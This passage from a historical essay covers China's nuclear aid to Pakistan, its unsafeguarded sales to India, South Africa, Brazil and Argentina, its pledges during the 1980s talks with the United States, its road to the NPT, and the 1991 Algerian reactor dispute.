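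Khan is a poor witness, though. Much of Albright and Brannan's criticism of his claims about Iran, in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, also applies here. He wrote his 2004 confession under intense pressure, with a strong motive to play down his own role and blame others. When the Post published a second article in 2010 based on his statements, he called it a pack of lies. Pakistan's foreign ministry had already dismissed the 2009 report as "baseless" (Democracy Now!, *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties*, 2009).

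Khan had less motive to blame China in this case, since doing so would not have helped him much against the charge of selling secrets to Libya. Vanity is a bigger concern, because he gives himself a leading part. But American intelligence had pointed to a transfer of uranium as well as a design long before his account became public. The transfer therefore seems probable, though the figure of 50 kilograms comes only from Khan. If he was right, the transfer may be unique. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said in Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* that he knew of no other nuclear-weapon state that had given highly enriched uranium for military use to a country without the bomb.

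Pakistan's help to China is harder to assess. China had studied centrifuges since 1958 and ran a pilot plant at Hanzhong in the mid-1980s, but public evidence does not show how much Khan's people contributed to it.

### Denials, and what is still secret

Chinese officials denied helping Pakistan, though not always directly. In January 1980 Deng told the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, that China opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme, and then advised him not to mention the subject to the Pakistanis. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and Brown told Deng that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being while it strengthened Pakistan.

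In December 1982 the American ambassador in Beijing, Arthur Hummel, reported that Chinese officials had said privately that China had not helped any country develop nuclear weapons and would not do so. But they refused to give an "unequivocal answer" when he asked whether they were helping Pakistan make a nuclear explosive. According to the dates Khan gave, Pakistan already had the Chinese uranium or was about to get it.

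China's later denials were more categorical. In 1986 it signed a civilian nuclear agreement with Pakistan, which Chinese officials said was partly meant to dispel "irresponsible rumors". In May 1989 a Chinese diplomat told the American embassy that China had never helped Pakistan to develop nuclear weapons. The diplomat also denied a rumour about nuclear submarines, saying that China itself was very backward in that technology.

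The story remains incomplete almost as much because of American secrecy as because of Chinese denials. When the National Security Archive published its collection of State Department documents in 2004, the U.S. government had not declassified any intelligence reports on the subject. The CIA released the 1979 review and the January 1983 estimate in 2013, but Burr found that it had blacked out significant portions of the passages on technology sharing. Readers can see several of the agencies' conclusions but few of the reports behind them, and China and Pakistan have released nothing comparable.

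### Sales without safeguards to other countries

Besides selling nuclear goods to Pakistan, China sold uranium and heavy water to four other countries outside the NPT in the early 1980s without requiring IAEA safeguards. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors are good producers of plutonium.

| Buyer | What China supplied | Probable use |
|---|---|---|
| India | 130 to 250 tonnes of heavy water, 1982 to 1987 | Reactors that were the main source of plutonium for its weapons programme |
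| South Africa | 60 tonnes of heavy water, low-enriched uranium and uranium hexafluoride | A pilot enrichment plant and other nuclear projects |
| Brazil | About 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 3 and 20 per cent | Military nuclear research |
| Argentina | Uranium concentrate, uranium hexafluoride, uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and heavy water | A programme with both civilian and military potential |

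The quantities are estimates. For India, the Wisconsin Project's *A New China Syndrome* gives a narrower range of at least 130 to 150 tons and says the sales went through Alfred Hempel, a West German broker and former Nazi.

South Africa is the most awkward name on the list because China presented itself as a champion of African liberation. Zhou had lectured Kenyan nationalists on nuclear blackmail in 1963, but two decades later Chinese firms were supplying a white-minority government that was secretly building nuclear weapons.

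Money is the most likely reason for China's help. Its nuclear industry, built for weapons, employed between 100,000 and 150,000 people, and the government was cutting its support for the industry and telling it to turn to civilian work. Exports brought in foreign currency. Individual Chinese firms negotiated the contracts, often with middlemen, and the central government attached almost no conditions. Some of the middlemen may not have told the Chinese where the goods were going, and Beijing did not prohibit resale. The American estimate of January 1983 similarly concluded that China was flouting international standards to earn hard currency and for other national purposes, but was not trying to spread nuclear weapons in general.

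Beijing still bears responsibility for the sales to Argentina and South Africa. It could have asked for safeguards, as other suppliers did, and American diplomats had been complaining about the sales since at least June 1981. But careless selling is a different problem from deliberate help with a bomb, because a government can fix careless selling with export rules and officials to apply them. Deliberate help ends only when the government decides that the friend no longer needs it or that it does too much harm to the government's own interests.

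### Why China helped Pakistan

China's help is usually explained by its rivalry with India. The two countries had fought a border war in 1962, and in 1971 India signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union and helped to break Pakistan in two. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Pakistan was likely to fall further behind. The political scientist John Garver has argued that a Pakistani bomb would restore the balance in South Asia and keep India occupied there. Chinese officials came close to saying this themselves in April 1991, when they told the American embassy that Pakistan's programme was basically "defensive" and a check on Indian "hegemonism", while denying that China had contributed to it.

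If China helped Pakistan in order to hold India back, it is hard to explain why it also sold India heavy water for the reactors that made India's plutonium. The sales are easier to explain if export firms and a broker made them with little supervision from Beijing, but then Chinese leaders were either badly informed about their own industry or not very worried about India's plutonium. A Pakistani bomb also gave India another reason to build its own arsenal, part of which would be aimed at China.

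Garver also suggested that China wanted to avoid having to fight for Pakistan. If India threatened to crush its neighbour again, Beijing would have to go to war or stand by, as it largely had in 1971. A Pakistan with its own deterrent would spare China that choice. This fits the vague wording of the 1974 assurance, which offered Pakistan sympathy but did not promise that China would fight.

In the short run, however, the policy could have caused the war it was meant to prevent. In 1981 American officials worried that India might attack Pakistan's nuclear plants before they produced a weapon. State Department analysts thought an attack unlikely, partly because India would not want to antagonise China, but they also doubted that India and Pakistan would reliably deter each other if both had nuclear weapons. No available Chinese document shows whether leaders in Beijing weighed these dangers.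 At an arms control conference in Beijing in November 1992, a minority of the Chinese participants argued that if nuclear weapons had kept peace between the superpowers, rivals such as India and Pakistan should have the same chance. The National Security Archive thinks the officials who had backed help for Pakistan may have reasoned similarly.

Export earnings explain China's sales to South Africa or Brazil much better than its help for Pakistan. A firm that needed cash would not have lent Pakistan enough uranium for two bombs and then waived its return. If Khan's account is right, China got technology in exchange. China was still enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older method that uses far more electricity than centrifuges do. Its government decided in 1983 to develop centrifuges, so Khan's stolen designs would have had some value. But they cannot explain a promise made in 1974,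 before Khan had brought them to Pakistan, and China ended up buying centrifuges from Russia in the 1990s.

Security interests therefore seem the best explanation for the original decision, with the centrifuge exchange making it more attractive. They also explain why China helped Pakistan when it had reportedly refused Egypt and Libya, neither of which bordered India.

### What the NPT would have prohibited

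None of this broke the NPT, because China had not joined it. If China had been a party, Article I would clearly have prohibited the bomb design, the coaching and the 50 kilograms of uranium. Supplying the uranium would have been illegal even under safeguards, because it was for weapons. The secret promises of 1974 and 1976 would probably have been breaches too, because they encouraged Pakistan to acquire the bomb.

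Supplying the uranium hexafluoride would have broken either Article I or Article III of the treaty. If China knew that Khan would use it for weapons, Article I would have applied. If China had said it was for reactor fuel, Article III would have required safeguards, and Kahuta had none.

If China had been a member, its sales to India, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina would have violated the treaty because they lacked safeguards. The export rule in Article III covers uranium directly. It does not mention heavy water, but the Zangger Committee had put that on its trigger list in 1974. As a member, China could have made these sales if the buyers had accepted inspection of the goods, except for any sale that it knew would support a weapons programme, which Article I would have prohibited outright. South Africa is the most likely case.

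Some of China's conduct would have been legal under the treaty. It does not restrict security assurances, and it allows help for the Karachi reactor under safeguards. It also does not stop a nuclear-weapon state from accepting another country's help with enrichment, as China did at Hanzhong.

According to the Wisconsin Project, West German officials said that in 1986 China had sold Pakistan tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. Little public evidence supports the report. Tritium is neither source material nor special fissionable material, so only Article I could have applied, and an accuser would have had to show that the sale amounted to help with nuclear weapons.

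China kept helping Pakistan after its own public position softened. In 1984, soon after Premier Zhao Ziyang said in Washington that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons, American officials learned that Chinese scientists were at Kahuta, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing*. But China's help became less important in the second half of the decade. Pakistan had a bomb design, was enriching its own uranium, and was getting much of the sensitive equipment it still needed from Western companies. By the late 1980s it could probably put together a bomb. Article I of the NPT would forbid China to give such help again, but would not require it to admit to the earlier transfers or try to undo them. Joining the treaty would thus do much less harm to China's relations with Pakistan than it would have ten years before.

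## Pledges without the treaty, 1979 to 1987

The NPT would mainly have required China not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to insist on safeguards for its nuclear exports. Between 1983 and 1985 Chinese leaders promised to do both, while still refusing to join. They made most of these promises during negotiations with the United States over a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement, which American law requires before US companies can sell reactors or fuel to another country. The promises were mostly spoken, and US officials spent much of 1984 and 1985 trying to find out what they meant.

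### What China wanted

When China and the United States opened full diplomatic relations in January 1979, China had no nuclear power stations and belonged to none of the international nuclear bodies. That February Deng Xiaoping was still criticising the NPT, although he did not encourage more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

Deng's priority was economic growth. He wanted to quadruple national output in twenty years, but China was so short of electricity that, by one estimate, a fifth of its industrial capacity stood idle. Planners hoped to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, about 5 per cent of total generating capacity. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2005), a study for the US Congress, cites an estimate that the foreign reactors needed would cost $10 billion to $20 billion. Nuclear power would also free more oil for export and give the weapons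 industry civilian work.

China preferred American technology. Most reactor designs outside the Soviet Union derived from American ones, and US companies had experience handing over complete plans, which China needed to build its own reactors later. An agreement would also show that relations had recovered from a quarrel over American arms sales to Taiwan, and Chinese leaders hoped Washington would then relax its controls on other advanced technology.

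American companies wanted the deal too, because orders at home had dried up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But British, West German and Japanese firms were also seeking contracts, and in May 1983 France signed a memorandum on selling China four large reactors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011). So although China wanted American reactors, it could get reactors from other countries.

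### The suspension and the IAEA

The talks began in the autumn of 1981. American officials suspected that Chinese uranium had reached South Africa, that Chinese heavy water had reached Argentina, and that China was helping Pakistan to enrich uranium. China also refused to require safeguards on its exports. The United States suspended the talks in 1982. That September, China called the report about South Africa "sheer fabrication".

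In a December 1982 cable described by the National Security Archive, the US embassy in Beijing argued for more nuclear cooperation with China, reasoning that an agreement would encourage China to stay in close touch with Washington on nuclear issues. In Beijing in February 1983, Secretary of State George Shultz told American businessmen that China's policy on proliferation had to improve before there could be an agreement, and he invited a Chinese team to the United States. The two sides held five rounds of talks between July 1983 and April 1984. According to the American account, US negotiators repeated Shultz's condition in every round.

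China soon made a concession by applying to join the IAEA in September 1983. The agency's General Conference approved the application unanimously on 11 October. Wang Shu, the head of the Chinese delegation, said that China would seriously consider the agency's safeguards system but would not sign the NPT. Membership took effect on 1 January 1984.

At about the same time Chinese officials announced a "three-part policy" for nuclear exports:

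- buyers could use them only for peaceful purposes
- all of them would be under IAEA safeguards
- buyers could not pass them to a third country without China's consent

China had rejected the rule on safeguards as recently as 1982, so this was a real change of position, but its public wording was looser. In September 1984 Jiang Xinxiong, the minister of nuclear industry, told the IAEA that China would "request the recipient countries to accept safeguards". Read literally, this wording allowed China to sell even if the recipient refused. President Ronald Reagan later told Congress, in a message published by the Reagan Library (1985), that the rule covered China's "future nuclear export commitments", so contracts that China had already signed may have been exempt. Chinese heavy water seems to have kept reaching India without safeguards until 1987, so either those contracts were exempt or China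 broke its promise.

The policy did not require full-scope safeguards either, so China could still sell Pakistan a safeguarded reactor.

China changed its terms for some buyers. In April 1985 it signed an agreement with Argentina, which had bought unsafeguarded uranium and heavy water from China a few years earlier. The agreement required each country to put what it bought from the other under IAEA safeguards. An agreement with Brazil from the same period had similar terms. These agreements are better evidence of a new policy than speeches, because they put conditions on sales.

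Enforcement at home was weak. China had no legal controls on nuclear exports, and it left both export decisions and relations with the IAEA to the Ministry of Nuclear Industry. The ministry was supposed to apply the new rules, but it also needed the export earnings, and it did not consult the Foreign Ministry about its contracts.

### Zhao's toast

In a toast at a White House state dinner on 10 January 1984, Premier Zhao Ziyang called the NPT discriminatory but said that China did not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation. He added that China did not engage in it, "nor do we help other countries develop nuclear weapons" (Reagan Library, 1984).

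The two governments had arranged this in advance. Paul Wolfowitz, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, wrote in a memorandum that it was meant to settle American worries about "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan". Wolfowitz thus privately treated the assistance as a fact, though China denied it.

Zhao's toast combined standard Chinese language with a new claim about China's own conduct. The Wisconsin Project's *China*, a collection of official statements, includes an August 1981 speech in which Yu Peiwen, China's delegate at the disarmament conference in Geneva, said that China did not "advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation". The speech predates the talks with Washington, so American pressure in those talks cannot explain the phrase. Yu also condemned the idea of a South African bomb, two months after the United States had prepared to complain about Chinese exports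 to South Africa, so disapproving of proliferation in general evidently did not stop the sales.

American officials noticed that this claim was in the present tense. The embassy in Beijing reported that China "will" not help others get nuclear weapons, but someone wrote on the cable that Zhao had not covered the future. The problem may have come partly from translation, since Chinese verbs do not mark tense. When American officials asked, the Chinese said privately that the promise applied to the future, but never put this in writing. Zhao also did not define "help".

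Even so, American officials gave the toast great weight. One said in June 1984 that China's assurances in effect had the force of law. Zhao had repeated the policy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later testified that this made it a directive to the whole government. But China had no export controls, so its officials had few means of carrying out such a directive.

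Zhao's statement and China's IAEA membership were enough for the Reagan administration to finish the agreement in time for the president's visit to Beijing. The last big dispute was over spent reactor fuel, which can be reprocessed to extract plutonium. American law required China to get US consent before reprocessing, and Beijing objected that this infringed its sovereignty. It gave way in April, in return for a promise that Washington would not use its consent rights to hold back China's nuclear industry. On 30 April 1984 Reagan watched officials initial the text. Two weeks later the Pentagon raised no objection and said that China had "endorsed principles and practices of nuclear nonproliferation", in a memorandum kept in the Reagan Library's *JGR/China-U.S. Nuclear Agreement* folder.

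### The visit to Kahuta

That confidence faded soon after Reagan's trip, when reports emerged that Chinese scientists had recently visited Kahuta, where Pakistan was enriching uranium for weapons. In June Senator Alan Cranston accused China of helping with the centrifuges there, and the New York Times published leaked intelligence about Chinese nuclear aid, including a possible bomb design. Administration officials told the newspaper that the information was not conclusive, but they put the agreement on hold.

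Chinese officials first told the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, that the scientists had been gathering information as part of a long-running technical exchange. Later they said privately that the visitors were low-level officials who would not go again. These explanations do not fit together very well, because if the visit was a routine part of an approved exchange, there was no obvious reason to stop it or to stress the visitors' low rank.

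Whether the visit broke Zhao's promise depends on whether China's specialists helped Pakistan or only learned from it. China wanted centrifuges of its own and could learn from Pakistan's. But China had been enriching uranium for two decades, and its specialists probably shared some of what they knew.

China may also have had a narrower idea than the United States of what counted as help with nuclear weapons. Western suppliers began to treat enrichment know-how as specially sensitive only in the late 1970s, and they did not all agree on the rules. A Chinese official could have believed that technical exchanges on enrichment were not weapons aid. This is hard to accept as a full excuse for Kahuta, because Washington had been raising its concerns about Pakistan since at least 1982. The United States could not accept this view, since getting the enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of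 making a bomb.

In public, the Chinese government responded with irritation. Vice Premier Li Peng said on 20 June that the United States would be the first to lose money if Congress delayed or blocked the agreement. Two days later the New York Times reported that China would give no further assurances. "Either you believe us or you don't," one official told the paper. The Chinese argued that their premier's word was at stake, but the Americans were mostly asking what his words covered.

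On 18 January 1985, Li told Xinhua, the official news agency, that China had no intention, "either at the present or in the future", of helping non-nuclear countries to develop nuclear weapons. Kan and Holt quote another English version, in which he said that China "does not and will not" do so. That version is a plain promise, whereas Xinhua's describes an intention, which a government can change. Li did not say in either version whether helping a country to enrich uranium counted as helping it to develop weapons.

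### The unsigned summary

Richard Kennedy, the US ambassador-at-large for non-proliferation, tried to settle the remaining questions in Beijing in the first half of 1985. He had drawn up a classified "Summary of Discussions" that set out Washington's understanding of China's promises, reportedly including a promise not to help Pakistan's weapons programme in any way. Chinese officials refused to sign it but, according to American officials, said it was consistent with their own view of their policies.

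In July the Washington Post reported that China had given "new written assurances", but an American had written them. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, ridiculed the arrangement at a House hearing. He said that Kennedy had written down his own understanding, the Chinese had "nodded their assent", and Kennedy had hurried home to report a diplomatic triumph.

Kennedy's discussions were more useful than Markey acknowledged. Kennedy testified that the Chinese had made clear that their promise covered all nuclear explosives. This closed the loophole India had used in 1974, when it called its nuclear test a "peaceful" explosion. The talks also made it harder for China to claim later that it had misunderstood what the United States expected. There is no sign that Chinese officials disputed the summary's contents.

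But other governments could not hold China to a secret American document, and China has never publicly acknowledged what was in it. Beijing may have refused to sign because it wanted to keep some freedom to help Pakistan. The refusal could also have been more innocent, since signing would have meant singling out a close ally at the request of the United States and coming close to admitting that there was something to stop.

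### The conditions Congress added

Li Peng and the US energy secretary, John Herrington, signed the cooperation agreement on 23 July 1985. Its terms were unusually lenient. Adelman told Reagan that the Chinese had "adamantly refused" to accept IAEA safeguards on what the United States supplied. Article 8 instead provided for visits and exchanges of information, and left the details for later. Article 5 required both sides to agree before China could reprocess American fuel, but each also promised to consider such requests "favorably".

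The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, found the agreement's wording vague but saw no reason to reject it. It argued in *Nuclear Agreement* (1985) that the lack of safeguards might make little practical difference, because China could already make its own bomb material and had little reason to divert American fuel. It reached no conclusion about China's record on proliferation because the CIA refused to share its intelligence.

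Members of Congress disagreed about whether to make an exception for China. Stephen Solarz, a Democrat from New York, argued that China could already help other countries build weapons, so the United States would lose little by approving the agreement and might draw China into the non-proliferation system. Markey replied that leniency towards China would leave Washington without an objective standard to apply to Pakistan, India or South Africa. Solarz was probably right that American reactors would add little to the danger. But his argument was a poor reason to ship them before China had shown it would keep its promises, since the prospect of sales was Washington's main source of influence.

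China made another concession while Congress was considering the agreement. On 24 September 1985 it told the IAEA General Conference that it would offer to place some of its civilian plants under safeguards, according to an editor's note in *China-United States* (1985), a published text of the agreement. Until then it had been the only nuclear-weapon state without a safeguards arrangement of any kind. The offer committed it to little, since China would choose the plants. The timing suggests that the offer was partly meant for Congress. But China went on to negotiate a formal safeguards agreement, which it signed in September 1988, nearly three years after Congress had finished its review.

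Senator John Glenn of Ohio wanted to require checks on American exports equivalent to IAEA safeguards. Congress chose a milder course that demanded more of the president than of China. The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 99-183* (1985), approved the agreement but prohibited any export under it until the president had reported on China's record and certified three things:

- that the visits and exchanges of information would effectively ensure peaceful use
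- that China had supplied more information about its policies and was not violating the part of US law that cuts off nuclear exports to countries that help others towards the bomb
- that the promise to consider China's requests favourably would not prejudice American decisions

Congress would then have thirty days in session to respond before exports could begin. The Senate approved the resolution by voice vote, and the House then passed it by 307 votes to 112. Reagan signed it on 16 December and stressed in a statement that the decision to certify belonged exclusively to the president (Reagan Library, 1985). The agreement took effect two weeks later.

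Reagan never made the certification, and no president did until January 1998. The condition about China's conduct was probably the main obstacle. Administration officials had testified that they were satisfied with China's promises, but a certification had to reflect everything the government knew, including its intelligence on Pakistan. The agreement was therefore in force for twelve years without allowing any reactor sales.

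China did not withdraw its promises, even though it had received no American reactors in return. In February 1987, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, it signed two protocols to the treaty that made the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. The next month Qian Qichen, a vice foreign minister, repeated Zhao's words almost exactly. These steps are some evidence that the new policy was more than a bargaining move. But China had other reasons to keep the policy. It was still buying nuclear technology from France, Britain and Japan, whose governments also wanted assurances of peaceful use. Repeating a promise also required little of China, and its help for Pakistan continued on a smaller scale.

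### Why Deng did not sign

China was willing to join other arms control treaties. It joined the Antarctic Treaty in June 1983 and the Outer Space Treaty that December. (In November 1985 the GAO listed both among the treaties China had not signed, apparently by mistake.) But Mao's government had never made the Antarctic a matter of principle, as it had the NPT.

Domestic politics explains much of why China made pledges without joining the treaty. In the early 1980s Deng was consolidating his power and pushing through economic reforms that conservatives in the party disliked. Joining would have been an obvious break with Mao and given those conservatives an easy way to attack Deng. He could get much of the same benefit abroad from a toast in Washington or an export rule, with less risk at home.

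Chinese officials also saw their country as a leader of the Third World, and in 1982 they announced an "independent foreign policy" of keeping their distance from both superpowers. This was a weaker reason to stay out of the NPT than it sounded, because most developing countries had joined by then. But the old objection to the treaty was sincere enough that officials kept raising it while making new promises. On 25 June 1985 Qian Jiadong, the disarmament ambassador, repeated that the spread of weapons to new countries was just one side of the problem. Two days later he told the Geneva conference that China "disapproves of nuclear proliferation".

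Few people in the government were in a position to argue for joining the treaty. The Foreign Ministry had set up a small disarmament division only in 1982, and none of its experts took part in the talks with Washington. The Chinese negotiators came mostly from the nuclear industry and the state science commission, whose main interest was getting reactors.

Pakistan was probably another reason China stayed outside the treaty. Article I of the NPT would have turned Zhao's statement into a legal obligation not to assist Pakistan's weapons programme "in any way", and other members could have accused China of a breach over Kahuta. As long as its exchanges with Pakistan's enrichment programme continued, China was better off with promises it could interpret for itself. No available Chinese document shows that leaders reasoned this way, but such reasoning would fit their refusal to sign Kennedy's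 summary.

China also lost little by staying out of the treaty in these years. American negotiators urged it to join throughout the talks but never made membership a condition of the agreement.

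## The decision to join, 1987 to March 1992

When Qian Qichen repeated Zhao's pledge in March 1987, China had announced no plan to join the NPT. Within about a year, officials in Beijing had begun to discuss joining. The discussions lasted more than three years, and much of the most visible foreign pressure, including a dispute over a reactor in Algeria, came only in the last few months.

### A closed debate

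Officials from several Chinese agencies, interviewed in 2000 and 2001, said the debate over joining began in late 1987 or early 1988. No internal papers from the debate are public. By the time of the interviews, joining had become a respectable decision, and officials had good reason to present it as carefully considered. Their account of the motives is therefore less reliable than their dates, though a few articles that Chinese specialists wrote during the debate support parts of that account.

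According to these officials, China's position had come to look odd because its pledges of the mid-1980s already covered nearly everything the NPT would require of it. They believed that joining would change little and that the main obstacle was ideological. They read the treaty fairly, but they assumed that China would keep its promises.

In the meantime China joined smaller agreements. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it joined a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft in February 1989 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed in February 1991. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the seabed treaty began as a joint American and Soviet draft, so China evidently no longer considered superpower authorship enough reason to refuse a treaty.

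Some of the argument appeared in print, including Yu Zhiyong's "additional thoughts" on the NPT, published in a Chinese journal of world economics and politics in June 1988. Yu argued on security grounds that the treaty would help prevent new nuclear states, open or secret, from emerging in East Asia. The obvious candidates were Japan and Taiwan. Both had already ratified the treaty, but it would keep restraining them only if it remained in force after 1995, when its members were to decide how long it should last.

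Colonel Zou Yunhua, an arms control specialist in the Chinese army, went further in a foreign policy journal in the spring of 1990. She wrote that the treaty had defects but was still "the pillar of current non-proliferation regime". She thought it undeniable that the treaty had reduced the number of countries close to having a bomb and slowed their progress. She also described it as a bargain in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons to promote disarmament and get help with nuclear energy. The People's Daily commentator who attacked the treaty in 1968 had mentioned neither disarmament nor help with nuclear energy. An army officer was unlikely to publish such views without approval, so her article suggests that at least part of the military was ready to accept membership.

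Zou listed the "continuous leakage" of nuclear weapon designs and know-how among the dangers that made the treaty more necessary. China had almost certainly given Pakistan a weapon design less than ten years earlier. Nothing in her argument suggests she had this in mind, and she may not have known about it.

### Four considerations

The interviews and articles point to four considerations that moved officials towards joining.

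One was progress in arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Beijing had always said that the NPT tied the hands of weak countries while the superpowers went on arming. Chinese officials now pointed to a series of developments:

- a joint statement in November 1985 that neither superpower could win a nuclear war
- the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also removed Soviet missiles in Asia that could reach China
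- agreements in 1990 on conventional forces in Europe, on destroying chemical weapons and on limiting nuclear tests
- talks on cutting long-range nuclear weapons, which Chinese analysts expected to succeed in 1990

A senior army specialist said that the slowing of the arms race was especially important in winning the military's support. The superpowers signed the treaty on long-range weapons on 31 July 1991, later than the Chinese had expected and ten days before China announced that it would join the NPT. They still had far more warheads than China, so the old objection had not been fully met. But officials could now say that the world had changed, without admitting that China's original position had been wrong.

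More developing countries were also joining the treaty, which made it harder for China to oppose it on their behalf. Vietnam and Uganda joined in 1982, North Korea in 1985, Colombia in 1986 and Saudi Arabia in 1988. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia had cast the only votes against the treaty at the UN in 1968, as Beijing would have wished. Albania joined in September 1990, Zambia in May 1991 and Tanzania in June 1991, according to the American government's list of parties, so only Cuba was still outside the treaty when China announced its decision.

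The third consideration was the fear of new nuclear states, which Yu and Zou had both written about. Taiwan, although a party to the NPT, had done nuclear work that could have led to a bomb, and the United States had made it shut that work down in 1988. In August 1991 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen told his Japanese counterpart that North Korea's nuclear activities were "a matter of great concern for China as well", according to the Wilson Center's *Kaifu Toshiki’s August 1991 Visit to China*. He denied that China had supplied technology for the reactor that North Korea was building.

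Officials in the nuclear industry hoped that membership would give them access to American reactors. The 1985 cooperation agreement was still dormant, and joining would presumably make it easier for an American president to certify China's good conduct. This hope won over officials who might otherwise have opposed the treaty, because it would restrict exports that earned the industry money.

### Observers in Geneva

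In August 1990 China sent diplomats to observe the fourth NPT review conference in Geneva. They could watch how members used the treaty and judge its prospects before the 1995 decision on extending it, without committing China to anything. The US government welcomed the step. In July 1991 the paper *Administration's Actions with Respect to Proliferation Concerns* cited the observers as evidence that American dialogue with China had "paid off".

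Zou had predicted that this conference would end with better results than earlier ones, but its members could not agree on a final declaration, mainly because they disagreed about banning nuclear tests. This failure could have given China a reason to stay out of the treaty, but the debate in Beijing continued to move towards membership.

### Sanctions after June 1989

By then China had been under sanctions for more than a year. After the army killed demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, the United States suspended arms sales and high-level visits, and Western governments and Japan held back new loans. In early 1990 Congress formally suspended nuclear cooperation, which created a second legal obstacle to American reactor sales to China. In the summer of 1991 the United States was still refusing to support international development loans to China unless they served basic human needs.

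Some contacts resumed quickly, and in December 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the US national security adviser, went to Beijing, partly to stop a sale of missiles to Syria. He received a general promise that China would not sell medium-range missiles to Middle Eastern countries, Time reported in *China for Sale Tools of Destruction*. Weapons exports were thus one of the few subjects the two governments had strong reasons to keep discussing.

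Chinese leaders set out to restore the country's reputation as a responsible power, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait gave them an early opportunity. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, China could have vetoed the November 1990 resolution authorising the use of force against Iraq, but it abstained. President George H. W. Bush received Qian in Washington the next day.

Japan did the most to end China's isolation. It supplied about 70 per cent of development aid to China and had suspended much of this in 1989. According to *Chinese/Japanese Relations* (1991), by the British Foreign Office's Far Eastern Department, Japan took the initiative in arguing for an end to the sanctions before the G7's Houston summit in July 1990. Its loan to China for 1990 to 1994 was 810 billion yen.

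### The Algerian reactor

In early 1991 American analysts learned from satellite photographs that Algeria was building a nuclear reactor near Ain Oussera, about 130 kilometres south of Algiers. China was supplying it. The IAEA didn't know about the reactor, and no safeguards applied to it. Neither Algeria nor China had joined the NPT.

The site looked suspicious because it was remote and had no power lines, and an anti-aircraft missile battery stood nearby. The cooling towers also seemed large enough for a reactor of up to 50 megawatts, although Algeria and China described a 15-megawatt reactor. State Department analysts later told Senator Joseph Biden that a 50-megawatt reactor could, depending on its fuel, make enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year.

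American agencies disagreed about what this meant. Burr (2007) published the declassified file in *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance*. Military intelligence believed the reactor was for weapons, while State Department analysts were worried but not convinced. Some of the evidence had innocent explanations. The missiles had been there only during the Gulf War and were gone by the end of March. The design resembled that of a research reactor near Beijing, and China had a history of building research reactors with more cooling than they needed. But nobody in Washington could fully explain the towers.

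The dispute became public on 11 April 1991, when the Washington Times reported that China was helping Algeria to develop nuclear weapons. A day earlier, Algeria had expelled the British military attaché after finding him taking photographs near the site. Leonard Spector, a proliferation expert, told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed "to be operating without restraint" as a supplier (*China May Be Giving A-Arms Aid to Algeria*). The State Department said it had no reason to conclude that China had agreed to help with weapons.

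China's first response came from a Foreign Ministry official, who told Time, "We have never heard of that," and changed the subject. The ministry may really have known little about the sale, since the nuclear industry had for years made export contracts without consulting it.

On 30 April the ministry issued a detailed defence. It said that the reactor was for research, with a designed power of 10 megawatts, and that the claim that Algeria could use it to make weapons was groundless. China had made the agreement with Algeria in February 1983, before it joined the IAEA, so the question of safeguards had not arisen. Algeria had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and would soon discuss inspection with the IAEA.

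China made its agreement with Algeria before it pledged in 1984 to export nuclear goods only under safeguards. As Reagan had described the pledge to Congress, it covered future commitments, and on that reading the Algerian deal was exempt. China instead argued that it had not yet joined the IAEA, which proved little because IAEA membership does not oblige a country to require safeguards on what it sells. According to Algerian officials, construction began only in 1986, and China could have asked for inspections at any point before then. Argentina had sold Algeria a smaller research reactor under IAEA safeguards. If China had been a member of the NPT, Article III would have required it to sell its reactor under safeguards too.

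China had also been more open with Washington than the press suggested. In late 1988 Chinese officials gave Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, papers about the sale, including at least part of the contract. The papers listed a 15-megawatt reactor with low-enriched fuel. A former Pentagon official later suggested that China had shared them in case Washington found out about the reactor and accused it of breaking its pledge on safeguards.

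The Pentagon did not learn of the papers for more than two years. When the story came out in November 1991, the New York Times implied that Kennedy had suppressed them to avoid a quarrel with China. The declassified file shows instead that he had sent the papers, some of them in French and Chinese, to the State Department's intelligence bureau, which misplaced them and did not find them until March 1991. American officials had therefore spent weeks debating the size of a reactor whose stated specifications were in their own files. The contract would not have settled the matter, because the Pentagon official said that it did not fully match the satellite photographs.

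The United States pressed China and Algeria to accept inspections. American officials drew up other options in case the reactor was larger than claimed, but that part of the file is still withheld. France's foreign minister, Roland Dumas, raised the subject in Beijing, though European officials and companies refused to make their own nuclear trade with China depend on it. By early May Algeria had promised to let inspectors visit the finished reactor. On 29 May a Chinese diplomat in Washington gave an American official a paper on the project, and the official reported that China was encouraging Algeria to move quickly.

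IAEA inspectors first visited the reactor in January 1992, and Algeria joined the NPT three years later. Some doubts about the project's original purpose remain.

The affair also led China to include the Foreign Ministry in reviews of major nuclear export contracts. The ministry could now object that a sale would damage China's relations with other countries or break its promises, though it is unclear how much influence it had. The affair left resentment, particularly in the nuclear industry, where some officials suspected that the United States was using non-proliferation to keep a competitor out of the market.

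### The fight over trade status

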